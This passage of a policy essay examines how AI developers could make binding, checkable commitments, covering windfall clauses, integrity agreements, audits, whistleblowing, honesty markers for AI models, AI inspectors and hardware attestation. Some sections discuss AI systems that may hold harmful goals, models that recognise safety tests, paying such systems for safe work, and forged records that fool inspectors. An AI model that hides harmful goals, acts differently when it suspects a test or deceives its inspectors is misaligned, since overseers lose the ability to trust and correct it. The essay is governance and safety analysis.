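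An early breach could cost the developer even less. If it sold its most promising technology to an outsider years before any windfall, a judge might dismiss the lost donations as "remote speculation" and award almost nothing. The court also would not cancel the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. A clause that fixed much larger damages in advance might fail because English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest.

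The essay's most useful suggestion is to promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as unique, so they are more likely to order the company to hand them over than to award damages. The company could go further and issue special shares that have a claim only on profits above the threshold, doing so on the day it signs to leave itself fewer chances to change its mind.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model of a race to build transformative AI, firms rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause, even after they learn how capable their rivals are. But these firms are still racing and do not yet know which of them will have to pay. The law student's objection is about the firm that has already won and has nothing left to gain from its rivals' promises.

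The clause shares out the profits from winning and does not forbid any dangerous act. It might make firms less desperate to win, but it would not affect the $2 billion breach in the running example, because a profit of that size is far below 0.1% of gross world product.

### Corporate integrity agreements

A government agency can enforce a promise more easily than a charity can if it already controls something the company needs. In the United States, health-care providers accused of making false claims for public money can settle by signing a corporate integrity agreement with the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services. The provider accepts years of supervision, and in return the OIG agrees not to exclude it from Medicare and other federal health programmes. *CIAs and IAs in 2022* (Kirchner, 2023) counts 25 new agreements in 2022 and 31 in 2021, including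 integrity agreements, a related type.

An agreement from April 2026 lasts five years (HHS OIG, 2026). HIPAA Journal reports that providers commonly have to hire a compliance officer, set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and pay an Independent Review Organization to examine them every year. According to a presentation by HCCA, a professional association for compliance staff, the provider must give this reviewer all the records and staff it needs. The provider also has 30 days to report certain events, including substantial overpayments and probable violations of the law (HHS OIG, *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ*). These terms raise p, the chance of detection.

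The agreements also set penalties in advance. In a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Stipulated Penalties Review*, the provider has to prove that it complied fully and on time. This reverses the usual rule, under which the party alleging a breach has to prove it. A similar clause would help anyone enforcing a promise against an AI developer, because the developer knows more about its own training runs than outsiders do.

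Friendship Home Healthcare went through the whole sequence. In two annual reports, the outside reviewer found overpayments, and the company failed to repay them. The OIG demanded penalties, and in October 2019 a judge found three breaches and set the total at $1,322,500 (HHS, 2019). The company lost its appeal in June 2020. It still did not pay, so the OIG excluded the owners from federal health programmes for five years from January 2021, according to HHS OIG's *Grace and Theophilus Egbujor Excluded for Material Breach* (2021).

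Exclusion is usually the more serious threat, because the penalties can be small. HHS OIG's *Stipulated Penalties* lists payments of $1,600 and $74,000 in April 2025. A provider called Roberts ignored a demand for $24,000 and lost access to the programmes for six years (HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement*). More recently, Oglethorpe, which breached a 2021 agreement, accepted a ten-year exclusion starting in July 2026 that also covers its three top executives (Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements*).

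An AI developer could sign a similar agreement and stake its government contracts. If it expected $1 billion in profit from them, losing them would have the same effect as losing the $1 billion bond needed when p was 0.5, but the company would not have to set cash aside. OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general are the nearest existing equivalent, but they lack this schedule of outside reviews and fixed penalties.

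A developer that nobody has accused has less reason to accept such terms than health-care providers, who sign because the government has accused them of something and could otherwise exclude them. The agency must also be willing to carry out its threat. Patients can probably find another home-care provider, but a government whose armed forces depended on a developer's models might hesitate, as King Stephen did.

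### Microsoft's promise to European governments

Sometimes customers mainly fear that someone else will force the company to break its promise. In 2025 European governments worried that the United States might order American firms to cut off their cloud services. That April, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously" contest the order, in court if necessary. It said it would write the promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), writing for Microsoft in *One year on*, report that it has done so.

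The governments that signed these contracts can enforce Microsoft's promise, but the company promised only to fight in court. They could easily check whether Microsoft had filed a lawsuit, but would find it harder to prove that it had not fought vigorously. They would also struggle to claim damages, since nobody could know whether a better lawsuit would have succeeded. If Microsoft fought and lost, it could shut down the services without breaking the contract.

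For that case, Microsoft said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them. This reduces the harm to customers, provided that the copies are up to date and the partners can run them, but unlike a bond, it doesn't add to Microsoft's losses. It also depends less on Microsoft's attitude in a crisis.

An AI developer that promises to stop training faces a similar risk, because its government might order it to continue for military reasons. The developer cannot lawfully promise a foreign rival that it will disobey, but it could promise to challenge the order in court and, if the law allowed, to tell the rival about it. The rival would then have some warning before deciding whether to keep holding back.

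### Conditional promises between rivals

A developer that fears losing the market by stopping alone can promise to stop only if its rivals do. OpenAI made a related commitment in its 2018 charter, which is a statement of principles, not its founding legal document. The company promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

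The clause addresses the right problem but lacks most of what would make it binding. OpenAI would itself judge whether the other project shared its values and how close that project was to success. The clause names no penalty and gives the other project no right to demand help. A company in second place would have a financial reason to conclude that the leader was not careful enough.

Two rivals could write a firmer version. Each would promise to stop training when its model scores 60 on the agreed test, and would deposit a bond with the same independent holder. Neither promise would take effect until both firms had signed, so neither would risk stopping alone at the outset. Each could also resume training if the examiner found that the other had cheated.

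That last condition creates a weakness, because a false report of cheating would release both firms. Suppose the examiner checks every three months for two years, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that the rival has cheated. The chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. That is about twice the earlier one-sixth limit on lawful release, which assumed a 0.8 chance of detection. To stay within that limit, the firms would need to keep the chance of a false report to about 2% per check, or require a second examination before either could resume.

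Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its justification. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

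European law is somewhat more flexible, exempting some agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers who agreed to stop training would have a better reason than the carmakers did, but they would also be agreeing to limit a technology.

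Rivals would probably run less antitrust risk if they agreed on common safety tests and left each firm to decide when to stop, but they would have less assurance that the others would stop. They could ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would sue. Congress could exempt such agreements, or a regulator could impose the same limit on every firm, so that they would not need to promise each other anything. A company that says competition law prevents it from cooperating could show that it is sincere by publishing the terms it would accept and asking for permission.

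### A model of voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to test when conditional promises work better than a rule for everyone. Pairs of firms race through about 100 steps of development towards a prize of 10,000 units. At every step a firm can be safe, which costs 1 unit, or unsafe, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Firms in a population of 100 tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

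Two unsafe firms finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep the prize only with probability 1 − r, where r is the chance of disaster. Leaving aside their small earnings along the way, the two firms do better by both being safe when s(1 − r) < 1, which means r > 1 − 1/s. In the main results s is 1.5, so safety is better for the pair when r is above 33%.

Individual firms become careful only at a much higher risk, because a safe firm loses the whole prize to an unsafe one. Without any rule, safe behaviour spreads through the population only when the risk r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, two competing firms cut corners even though both would do better if neither did.

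Han and colleagues then let firms promise each other to be safe. This gives five strategies:

| Strategy | Makes the promise? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the other firm also promises, otherwise unsafe |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks its promise |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe, but honest about it |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but also punishes a firm that breaks its promise |

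Punishment slows down a firm that breaks its promise, but it also slows the punisher somewhat. When the risk is low, firms that refuse to promise and openly take risks are the most common. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, firms that punish become the most common. At higher risks, most firms act safely without promising anything.

The results were worse when firms could punish all unsafe behaviour, whether or not anyone had made a promise. If punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it discouraged risks that were worth taking. If it put a heavy burden on the punisher, it left many firms unsafe in the middle range. At r = 60%, voluntary promises produced less unsafe behaviour for most strengths of punishment. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

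Promises work in the model because they are conditional. A firm that refuses to promise escapes punishment but gains no advantage over the firms that do promise, because those firms also cut corners when racing against it. A developer that stops regardless of what its rivals do gives up this protection.

The model's case against regulation is weaker for frontier AI, because a disaster in the model harms only the firm that caused it. If a disaster also did outsiders ten times as much damage as the prize is worth, safety would be better for everyone together when r exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + 10), or about 3%, instead of 33%. Between those two figures, firms that refused to promise would benefit from taking risks that were bad for the world, and a compulsory rule would do better.

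The model also assumes that firms can see when a partner has cheated and can slow it down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheater's public reputation, but this may not slow a company that has already trained the AI model it wanted. The results are best read as a case for voluntary promises when regulators cannot judge the risk, breaches are easy to see and most of the harm would fall on the developers themselves.

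### Promises to AI systems

All these arrangements need someone who can go to court, and an AI system cannot. Some researchers nevertheless want developers to make deals with AI systems that may have harmful goals but are not yet powerful enough to take control. The AI would work safely and usefully for a few years, and humans would pay it later. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests a way to make the humans' promise to pay more believable.

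The developer would sign separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. In return, the developer agrees to pay that person if the AI works safely and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI that they will spend the money as the AI wishes. If the developer refuses to pay, these people can sue, because they are parties to an ordinary contract. Nardo's examples of suitable people include the philosopher Toby Ord and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

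The main weakness is that no court will enforce the promise these people make to the AI. They could keep the money, or accept a smaller sum from the developer in exchange for not suing. Using several people spreads the risk. If each of five people independently had an 80% chance of keeping their word, the AI would still receive only 80% of the money on average, but its chance of getting nothing would fall from 20% to about 0.03%. In the discussion below the proposal, Nardo says that most of the credibility will come from the character of these particular people, not from the legal mechanism.

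One commenter proposed depositing the money with an escrow agent, so the trusted people would decide whether the AI had earned it but would never hold it. The developer would then have to pay in advance. Another commenter warned against paying before people could reliably detect and stop a dangerous AI, since the money might help it do harm. But a promise to pay later is harder to believe, because the developer will already have benefited from the work.

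The developer also controls almost everything the AI sees, so it could show the AI a forged contract or a forged message from someone the AI trusts. Nardo admits to having no clever solution. An AI with free access to the internet would be harder to deceive but also harder to supervise.

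## Letting outsiders check compliance without seeing secrets

A company's best evidence that it has kept a commitment is often too sensitive to share. A developer could prove to a rival that it had stopped training a model by showing everything its computers had run since, but that would also reveal its research. The records might contain customers' data too, or details that would help a thief steal the model.

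Developers take precautions more readily when they expect their rivals to do the same, as OpenAI has also argued, so secrecy can weaken safety even when everyone is behaving well. Outsiders may doubt both whether a claim is true and whether it will stay true, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, so one successful check is not enough.

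A developer might not convince a suspicious rival that it was complying even if it showed the rival all the code running on its computers. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, that a program that looked like routine scheduling might be hiding the real research. The rival would need to have watched people write the code, or at least be sure that no hidden group was writing something else.

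A way around this is for an intermediary to see the secrets and pass on only a conclusion. The chance of detecting a breach, p, then depends on the chance a that the intermediary gets to see the evidence, the chance n that it notices what the evidence means, and the chance r that it reports what it found:

p = a · n · r

Suppose each of these is 0.9, so that p is about 0.73. In the running example, a breach would earn the company $2 billion and cost it $3 billion if caught. The expected loss is $2.19 billion, so the company keeps its promise. If doubt about the intermediary lowers r to 0.8, the expected loss falls to $1.94 billion, and the company would profit by breaking its promise.

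### Auditors

Investors have long relied on auditors, who read a company's private accounts and publish an opinion on them. In 2020, Brundage and co-authors proposed something similar for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted developers to make claims that outsiders could verify, and suggested ten ways to help, including third-party audits and more precise measurement of computing power. Their only recommendation on audits was a task force to study how to conduct and pay for them.

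*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what an audit should involve. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

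The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This breadth matters for a promise to stop training, because testing a developer's products would not reveal a model it trained in secret.

Auditors would interview staff and see the inner workings of the company's models, its training processes, records of how it allocates computing power, and minutes of its decisions. To protect the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version that still explained the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning.

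Each conclusion would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they changed. A developer can change a model within days, so Brundage and colleagues want occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring in between.

The report would use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much confidence readers should have in it. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information and more of the company, so they rely less on its word. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

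A company that suspects a rival of training in secret fears the kind of deception that only AAL-4 can rule out. An AAL-2 audit would therefore be weak support for an agreement between competitors who distrust each other. It could still reveal carelessness or a gap between a company's policy and its practice, and it would force a dishonest company to lie to more people.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice Brundage and colleagues found when they wrote. Developers usually granted private access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and had considerable influence over what assessors examined and published. For example, when the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like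 access", which would raise a, the chance of seeing the evidence. It would raise r less unless the evaluators could also publish their findings without the company's permission.

### Who pays the auditor

The company normally pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report would put $50 million at risk. If a lenient report has a 20% chance of coming to light, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the firm more than $250 million. A large firm with many other clients might lose that much, but a small specialist that depends on one or two developers does not have $250 million to lose.

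Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed the rules for a random group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants then polluted less.

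This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. The same remedy may be harder to apply to AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions again, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer handled a dangerous test result properly. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors who do not already work for the developers.

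Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People who move between developers and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new job. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

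The paper acknowledges that AI auditing has too few auditors, could decline into box-ticking and gives developers too little reason to take part. Governments could encourage participation by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health care and defence, and by requiring developers to carry insurance for AI risks. Insurers would want truthful reports because they would have to pay for accidents. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that audit or test AI, so they could profit if audits became standard. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to judge the quality of the first audits.

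An audit report also has no consequences for a company unless somebody acts on it. A developer could sign a contract under which it forfeits its bond if the auditor makes an adverse finding, or write into its charter that the auditor must report directly to the trustees.

### People whom a rival would believe

Christiano's approach starts with the people inside the company. In a blog post called "Honest organizations" and in the 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he considered how an AI project could prepare to be trustworthy before anyone was paying attention to it. A company that expects to join an agreement or face regulation could organise itself now so that others can easily verify its compliance later. He said in the interview that he knew of no private organisation that had really tried this.

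The company could choose its executives, directors and staff partly for their reputation among the people it wants to convince. It could also let in monitors whom those people already trust. Both groups would see the company's secrets but tell outsiders only whether it was keeping its commitments.

A reputation for honesty among colleagues is not enough to convince outsiders. Christiano gave the example of an official in China's defence establishment judging an American developer. The official has never worked with the developer's staff, so hearing that they have great integrity is little help. The official would worry that the company was secretly helping the American military, or that the whole agreement was a cover for American firms to cut corners while their competitors waited. The monitor must therefore be someone the official has independent grounds to trust, perhaps someone chosen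 by the official's own side.

A monitor who is loyal to a rival and competent enough to recognise hidden research could pass that research on to the rival. Christiano described this as a fine line between giving people enough insight to verify an agreement and giving away the research itself.

He also considered giving up secrecy. Companies could let their research leak to one another and agree on how to share the profits. The leader would need compensation for losing its lead, or would have to accept the loss because it made a catastrophe less likely. Two companies might manage this if they knew they were about equally advanced, since neither would lose much by sharing its research. It would be hardest if each thought it was ahead.

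Honesty mainly raises r, the chance that the intermediary reports a breach. Suppose a monitor would never lie but has only a 0.6 chance of seeing and recognising secret training. The expected loss from a breach is then $1.8 billion, still less than the $2 billion gain. Christiano was pessimistic about any serious agreement that relied on trust alone, and regarded trust as a supplement to monitoring and enforcement.

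The monitor also needs permission to speak publicly. A company could agree that its monitor will publish the same short statement every month, confirming that the company supplied every requested record and the monitor found no breach. If the monitor resigned or the company silenced them, the statement would not appear, and outsiders would know that something had changed without learning any secrets.

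Christiano can now test part of this idea. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. His presence may reassure people who know his work, but a rival would still want to know what the committee sees and what its members are allowed to say about it publicly.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are useful against a company that hides things from its monitors, because the company cannot choose them as it chooses its monitors. The more employees know about a breach, the more likely one of them is to report it. If 22 people know and each independently has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. That is just above the two-thirds chance of detection needed to deter the $2 billion breach.

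A careful company would tell fewer people about a secret project. With only five insiders, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls to about 23%. As AI systems do more of the work of training new models, a company may need fewer people to run such a project, so whistleblowing could become less reliable as the projects become more dangerous.

Legal protection can make insiders more willing to report. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who handle safety risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the act does not cover a promise made only in a private contract with a rival, so an employee who reported a breach to that rival might be violating a confidentiality agreement.

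The company could close this gap by giving all staff written permission to report breaches to a named examiner, who would keep the technical details secret. It could also promise a reward. If a whistleblower received 10% of a forfeited $1 billion bond, the reward would be $100 million, enough to make up for a lost career. If this raised each insider's chance of reporting from 5% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five insiders would report a breach would be about 67%. The examiner would have to check every report carefully, because such a large reward would also give people a strong reason to make false reports.

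### Promising honesty to AI models

An AI model is even less able than a rival to check what a developer says. Nardo's proposal for paying AI systems left this problem unsolved. Developers also have good reasons to lie to their models. They invent situations to test whether a model would help a terrorist or sabotage its owner, and the test may fail if the model detects it. A model that later receives a real offer, such as payment for revealing that it has harmful goals, could reasonably take it for another test.

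Lukas Finnveden suggested that companies adopt a public policy on when they will be honest with AI systems. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* considers which falsehoods a company could still tell without ruining its credibility, since safety testing depends on some of them. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which it presents as a rough draft of a policy that companies could adopt.

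The main device is a pair of reserved markers placed at the start and end of a statement. The company promises not to intentionally deceive its models in anything it writes between them. It would use the markers rarely, when a model might otherwise disbelieve something important. Statements without markers could be true or false, as they can be now.

The markers would be worthless if anyone could use them, so only designated administrators could authorise their use. The company's security staff would filter the markers and close imitations out of everything customers type. During training, the model would learn what the markers mean and how to tell them from similar text.

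The draft allows two exceptions. First, the text a model initially trains on may contain false statements between markers, because real discussions of the policy might include them. Second, a company may test a model with false marked statements if the model must withstand every kind of trick and the company cannot filter the markers out of the model's inputs. The company must first train that model not to expect the markers to signal truth.

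A company could get around the markers by making a model forget the policy, or by convincing the model that another company built it. The draft therefore forbids deceptive offers of cooperation to models that do not know the policy, with a similar exception for testing. It also says the company intends to compensate models for harm they suffer by helping it, particularly if the company deceived them. The company would keep the weights of every model it deploys, and records of experiments involving deception, so that it could compensate models later.

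The company would log every authorised use of the markers and every known unauthorised use. A compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report on whether the company had followed the policy. The draft encourages staff to report violations and promises not to retaliate against those who do. The company would also include internal documents and conversations about the policy in its training data, where possible, and would not remove evidence of violations. Future models could then read how the company had behaved. Forethought thinks an advanced model might be able to distinguish such a record, together with years of public discussion, from a forgery.

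These provisions address detection, but the commitment is still weak because the company appoints the compliance officer and the draft names no penalty for lying. Forethought also leaves open how a company could change the policy and which parts it could never change, but says a real policy should settle both. An outside auditor, instead of an employee, could review the log, and the company could deposit a bond that it would forfeit if the auditor found a false statement between the markers.

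Forethought is also unsure how to deal with deception that uses no words. A developer can alter a model's beliefs by training it further or by directly changing its internal activity. The model may then be unable to check whether the belief came with markers. Even checking that a marker is genuine is difficult, because the model would have to use an outside tool, and the developer could fake the tool's output.

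### An AI inspector

The same weakness affects a more ambitious idea, in which an AI system inspects a company on a rival's behalf. The AI could read all of a large developer's records and then be deleted, whereas a human auditor can read only a sample and remembers what it contained. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how this might work under the name "confidential monitoring and verification".

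Suppose company A wants to prove something to company B. They jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then writes a report that answers the questions and rates how good its access was, including whether it found any attempt to mislead it. Both companies receive the report, and the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

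Even short answers can reveal secrets, so the questions must be chosen carefully. A single yes or no reveals little, but 20 such answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities. If B could keep asking whether A's largest model was bigger than a given size, it would soon know the size almost exactly. The companies should therefore fix the number and wording of the questions, and the report should give the answers in a set form, since a freely written explanation could reveal much more.

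Both companies also have to trust the inspector. B may fear that an inspector built by A would ignore certain evidence, and A may fear that one built by B would store what it reads. Forethought hopes that the hardware could eventually prove both which program it is running and that the program cannot keep or leak the data. A simpler start would be to put a single computer in a room with representatives of both companies, if engineers can find a way to show them exactly what it is running.

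The hardest condition to meet is that the inspector must recognise faked records. A company could invent a complete set of logs, emails and meeting notes, and AI would make this easier. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is cheating. Suppose also that an honest company passes the inspection 95% of the time and a cheat passes 10% of the time. If A passes, B can lower its estimate to 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 2.6%. If forgeries are good enough to let a cheat pass 60% of the time, B's estimate falls only to about 14%. If a cheat passes as often as an honest company, B's estimate stays at 20%.

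Forethought suggests that developers of such tools start by building a system that tries to tell real surroundings from fake ones and measuring how often it succeeds. The inspector could also check the company's records against those of parties the company doesn't control, such as its electricity supplier and bank. Forethought imagines that robots might one day visit offices and interview employees. Until then, human inspectors could do this.

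Forethought considers the technology difficult because its most useful versions must be very reliable. It suggests starting with cases such as a business showing investors that it is financially sound without opening its detailed accounts, or a manufacturer proving that its materials are ethically sourced without naming its suppliers. An error in these cases would cost money but would not start an AI race.

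A related proposal, which Forethought calls structured transparency for democratic oversight, would cover institutions that have not volunteered to be checked. A public body would regularly deposit its internal records in a closed system. An AI would compare them with the body's public statements and report serious inconsistencies, without giving anyone access to the full records. Forethought argues that better oversight might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Human reviewers would still need to check the most serious findings, and the accused should have a chance to respond, because a false alarm could ruin an innocent person's reputation.

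An institution that resents an inspection has more reason to tamper with its records than one that requested it, which favours voluntary commitments. But a company that volunteers to win its rival's trust also gains from deceiving the inspector if it plans to cheat.

Confidential inspection could also help companies collude. Members of a price-fixing cartel want to know whether the others are following the agreement, without showing them their own records. Companies that use an AI inspector for a safety agreement could reduce suspicion of collusion by giving regulators the inspector's list of questions, which contains no secrets.

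### Checking a promise about computing power

Suppose a developer promises its rival that at least 20% of its computing power will go to safety research. In 2023 OpenAI made a similar public promise, committing 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI.

That wording shows why the companies must first agree on what to measure. "Secured to date" bases the amount on what a company has secured when it makes the promise. If a company with 20,000 chips promised a fifth of them and later grew to 100,000, the 4,000 promised chips would be only 4% of its total. The companies must also define safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer but also improves the product.

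Suppose they agree to count chip-hours over each 90-day period, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A developer with 100,000 identical chips has 216 million chip-hours available, so it must use at least 43.2 million, or 20%, for safety. (If its chips differed in computing power, the companies would have to count operations instead.) The developer's records show that it used 45 million, or 20.8%.

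The auditor, human or AI, first checks the labels by examining the work behind 400 randomly chosen chip-hours labelled as safety research. Forty of them, or 10%, turn out to be ordinary product development. If the same is true of 10% of all the labelled chip-hours, 40.5 million chip-hours of real safety research remain, or about 18.8% of the total. Allowing for sampling error, the true share probably lies between 18.1% and 19.4%, so the developer has very likely broken its promise. The developer would probably dispute many of the 40 cases. An AI inspector that read every record would not need to estimate the share from a sample, but it could still misjudge the work.

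The auditor then looks for chips that the developer never declared. An extra 20,000 chips would add 43.2 million chip-hours to the total:

| Stage of the check | Safety research, chip-hours | Total, chip-hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own records | 45 million | 216 million | 20.8% |
| After correcting the labels | 40.5 million | 216 million | 18.8% |
| After adding the undeclared chips | 40.5 million | 259.2 million | 15.6% |

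If the undeclared chips are in the developer's own data centre, its electricity bills may reveal them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts. But if a subsidiary rents the chips from a cloud provider abroad, neither the developer's logs nor its electricity bills will show them. The auditor would need payment records for the whole corporate group, or a tip from a finance employee who had seen the invoice.

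The rival only needs to know whether the share reached 20%, how confident the auditor is in that answer, and whether the auditor had access to every part of the company it asked to see. The report to the rival should leave out even the exact share, because a rival that knew how much computing power went to safety research could combine it with other leaks to estimate how much the developer was spending on its next model. The developer should receive the auditor's full reasoning so that it can correct mistakes before the report goes out.

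## Commitments enforced by chips, cryptography and AI agents

A developer could alter its records before an auditor reads them. Cryptography can expose some alterations, and specially built chips could block the developer from doing what it has committed not to do.

### Publishing a hash now and the document later

The simplest cryptographic tool is a hash, a short code that a public formula computes from a document of any length. With SHA-256, a common formula, "hello" produces a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash, or to work backwards from a hash to a long document. A company can therefore publish a hash now and reveal the document later, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the document hasn't changed.

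Suppose a developer promises to stop training if its model scores above 60 on a test of 400 questions. It keeps the questions secret so they don't end up in the model's training data. Its rival fears that if the model scores 65, the developer will secretly swap in harder questions. So in March, before training starts, the developer publishes the hash of a file containing the questions and marking rules in a newspaper. In September it reports a score of 55 and gives the rival the file. The file's hash matches the published one, so the rival knows the developer had settled on these questions and rules by March.

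The match does not show that the questions were good, that the developer marked the answers honestly, or that it had not trained the model to fail. The developer might also have published ten hashes for ten different tests, planning to reveal only the test with the lowest score. The two firms must therefore agree in advance that only one hash counts and that failing to reveal the document is a breach.

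The rival could guess the contents of a short document. If the whole document were "We will stop at a score of 60", the rival could hash that sentence with every number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an auditor could use hashes to help check a training run. Each chip would copy the contents of its memory at random moments and keep a hash of each copy in secure hardware. Later, the developer would show the auditor the full copies, with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. The developer could not leave out an incriminating copy, because its hash would still be on the chip. If a secret project used 5% of a chip's time, there would be about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) that at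 least one of 60 copies would catch it.

### Attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation applies a similar idea to software. When a computer starts, its hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then check what the computer is running before trusting it, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

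Apple has used attestation since 2024 to back a promise to its customers. When a request needs a larger AI model than an iPhone can run, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. Under *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that these servers will use the customer's data only to answer the request and then delete it, and that nobody else, including Apple's staff, will see it.

Before sending a request, the phone checks each server's certificate and signed measurement. It compares the measurement with a public log of every version of the server software. The phone sends the request only if the measurement matches an entry, and encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.

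Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. It also publishes the software itself, normally within 90 days, and pays researchers who find serious flaws. Apple could still write a version that recorded customers' requests, but it would have to list that version publicly before any phone would use it. Researchers might then need up to three months to get the software and find the change.

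Customers still have to trust Apple, because it designs the server chips, approves the software and writes the phone program that carries out the check. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the release of that program's source code, which lets outsiders look for mistakes.

The hardware is harder for outsiders to examine. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. A relay run by another company hides where each request came from, which makes it harder to spy on a particular person. Apple also pays an independent auditor to examine how it prepares and protects the servers, and publishes a report every quarter. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

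Attestation can also miss changes to a server. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that a researcher altered a test server without attestation revealing it, and that Apple has since fixed the flaw.

In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions: a permanent ledger of all the hardware in the system, and attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers for the components most useful to a data thief. A single dishonest manufacturer could not vouch for false software. Rival AI developers could use the same approach if they did not trust each other's suppliers.

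A customer's phone enforces Apple's promise by withholding their data, but a rival has nothing similar to withhold from a developer that promises to stop training. Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation makes it harder to falsify a record of what a computer did but does not stop its owner from running other software.

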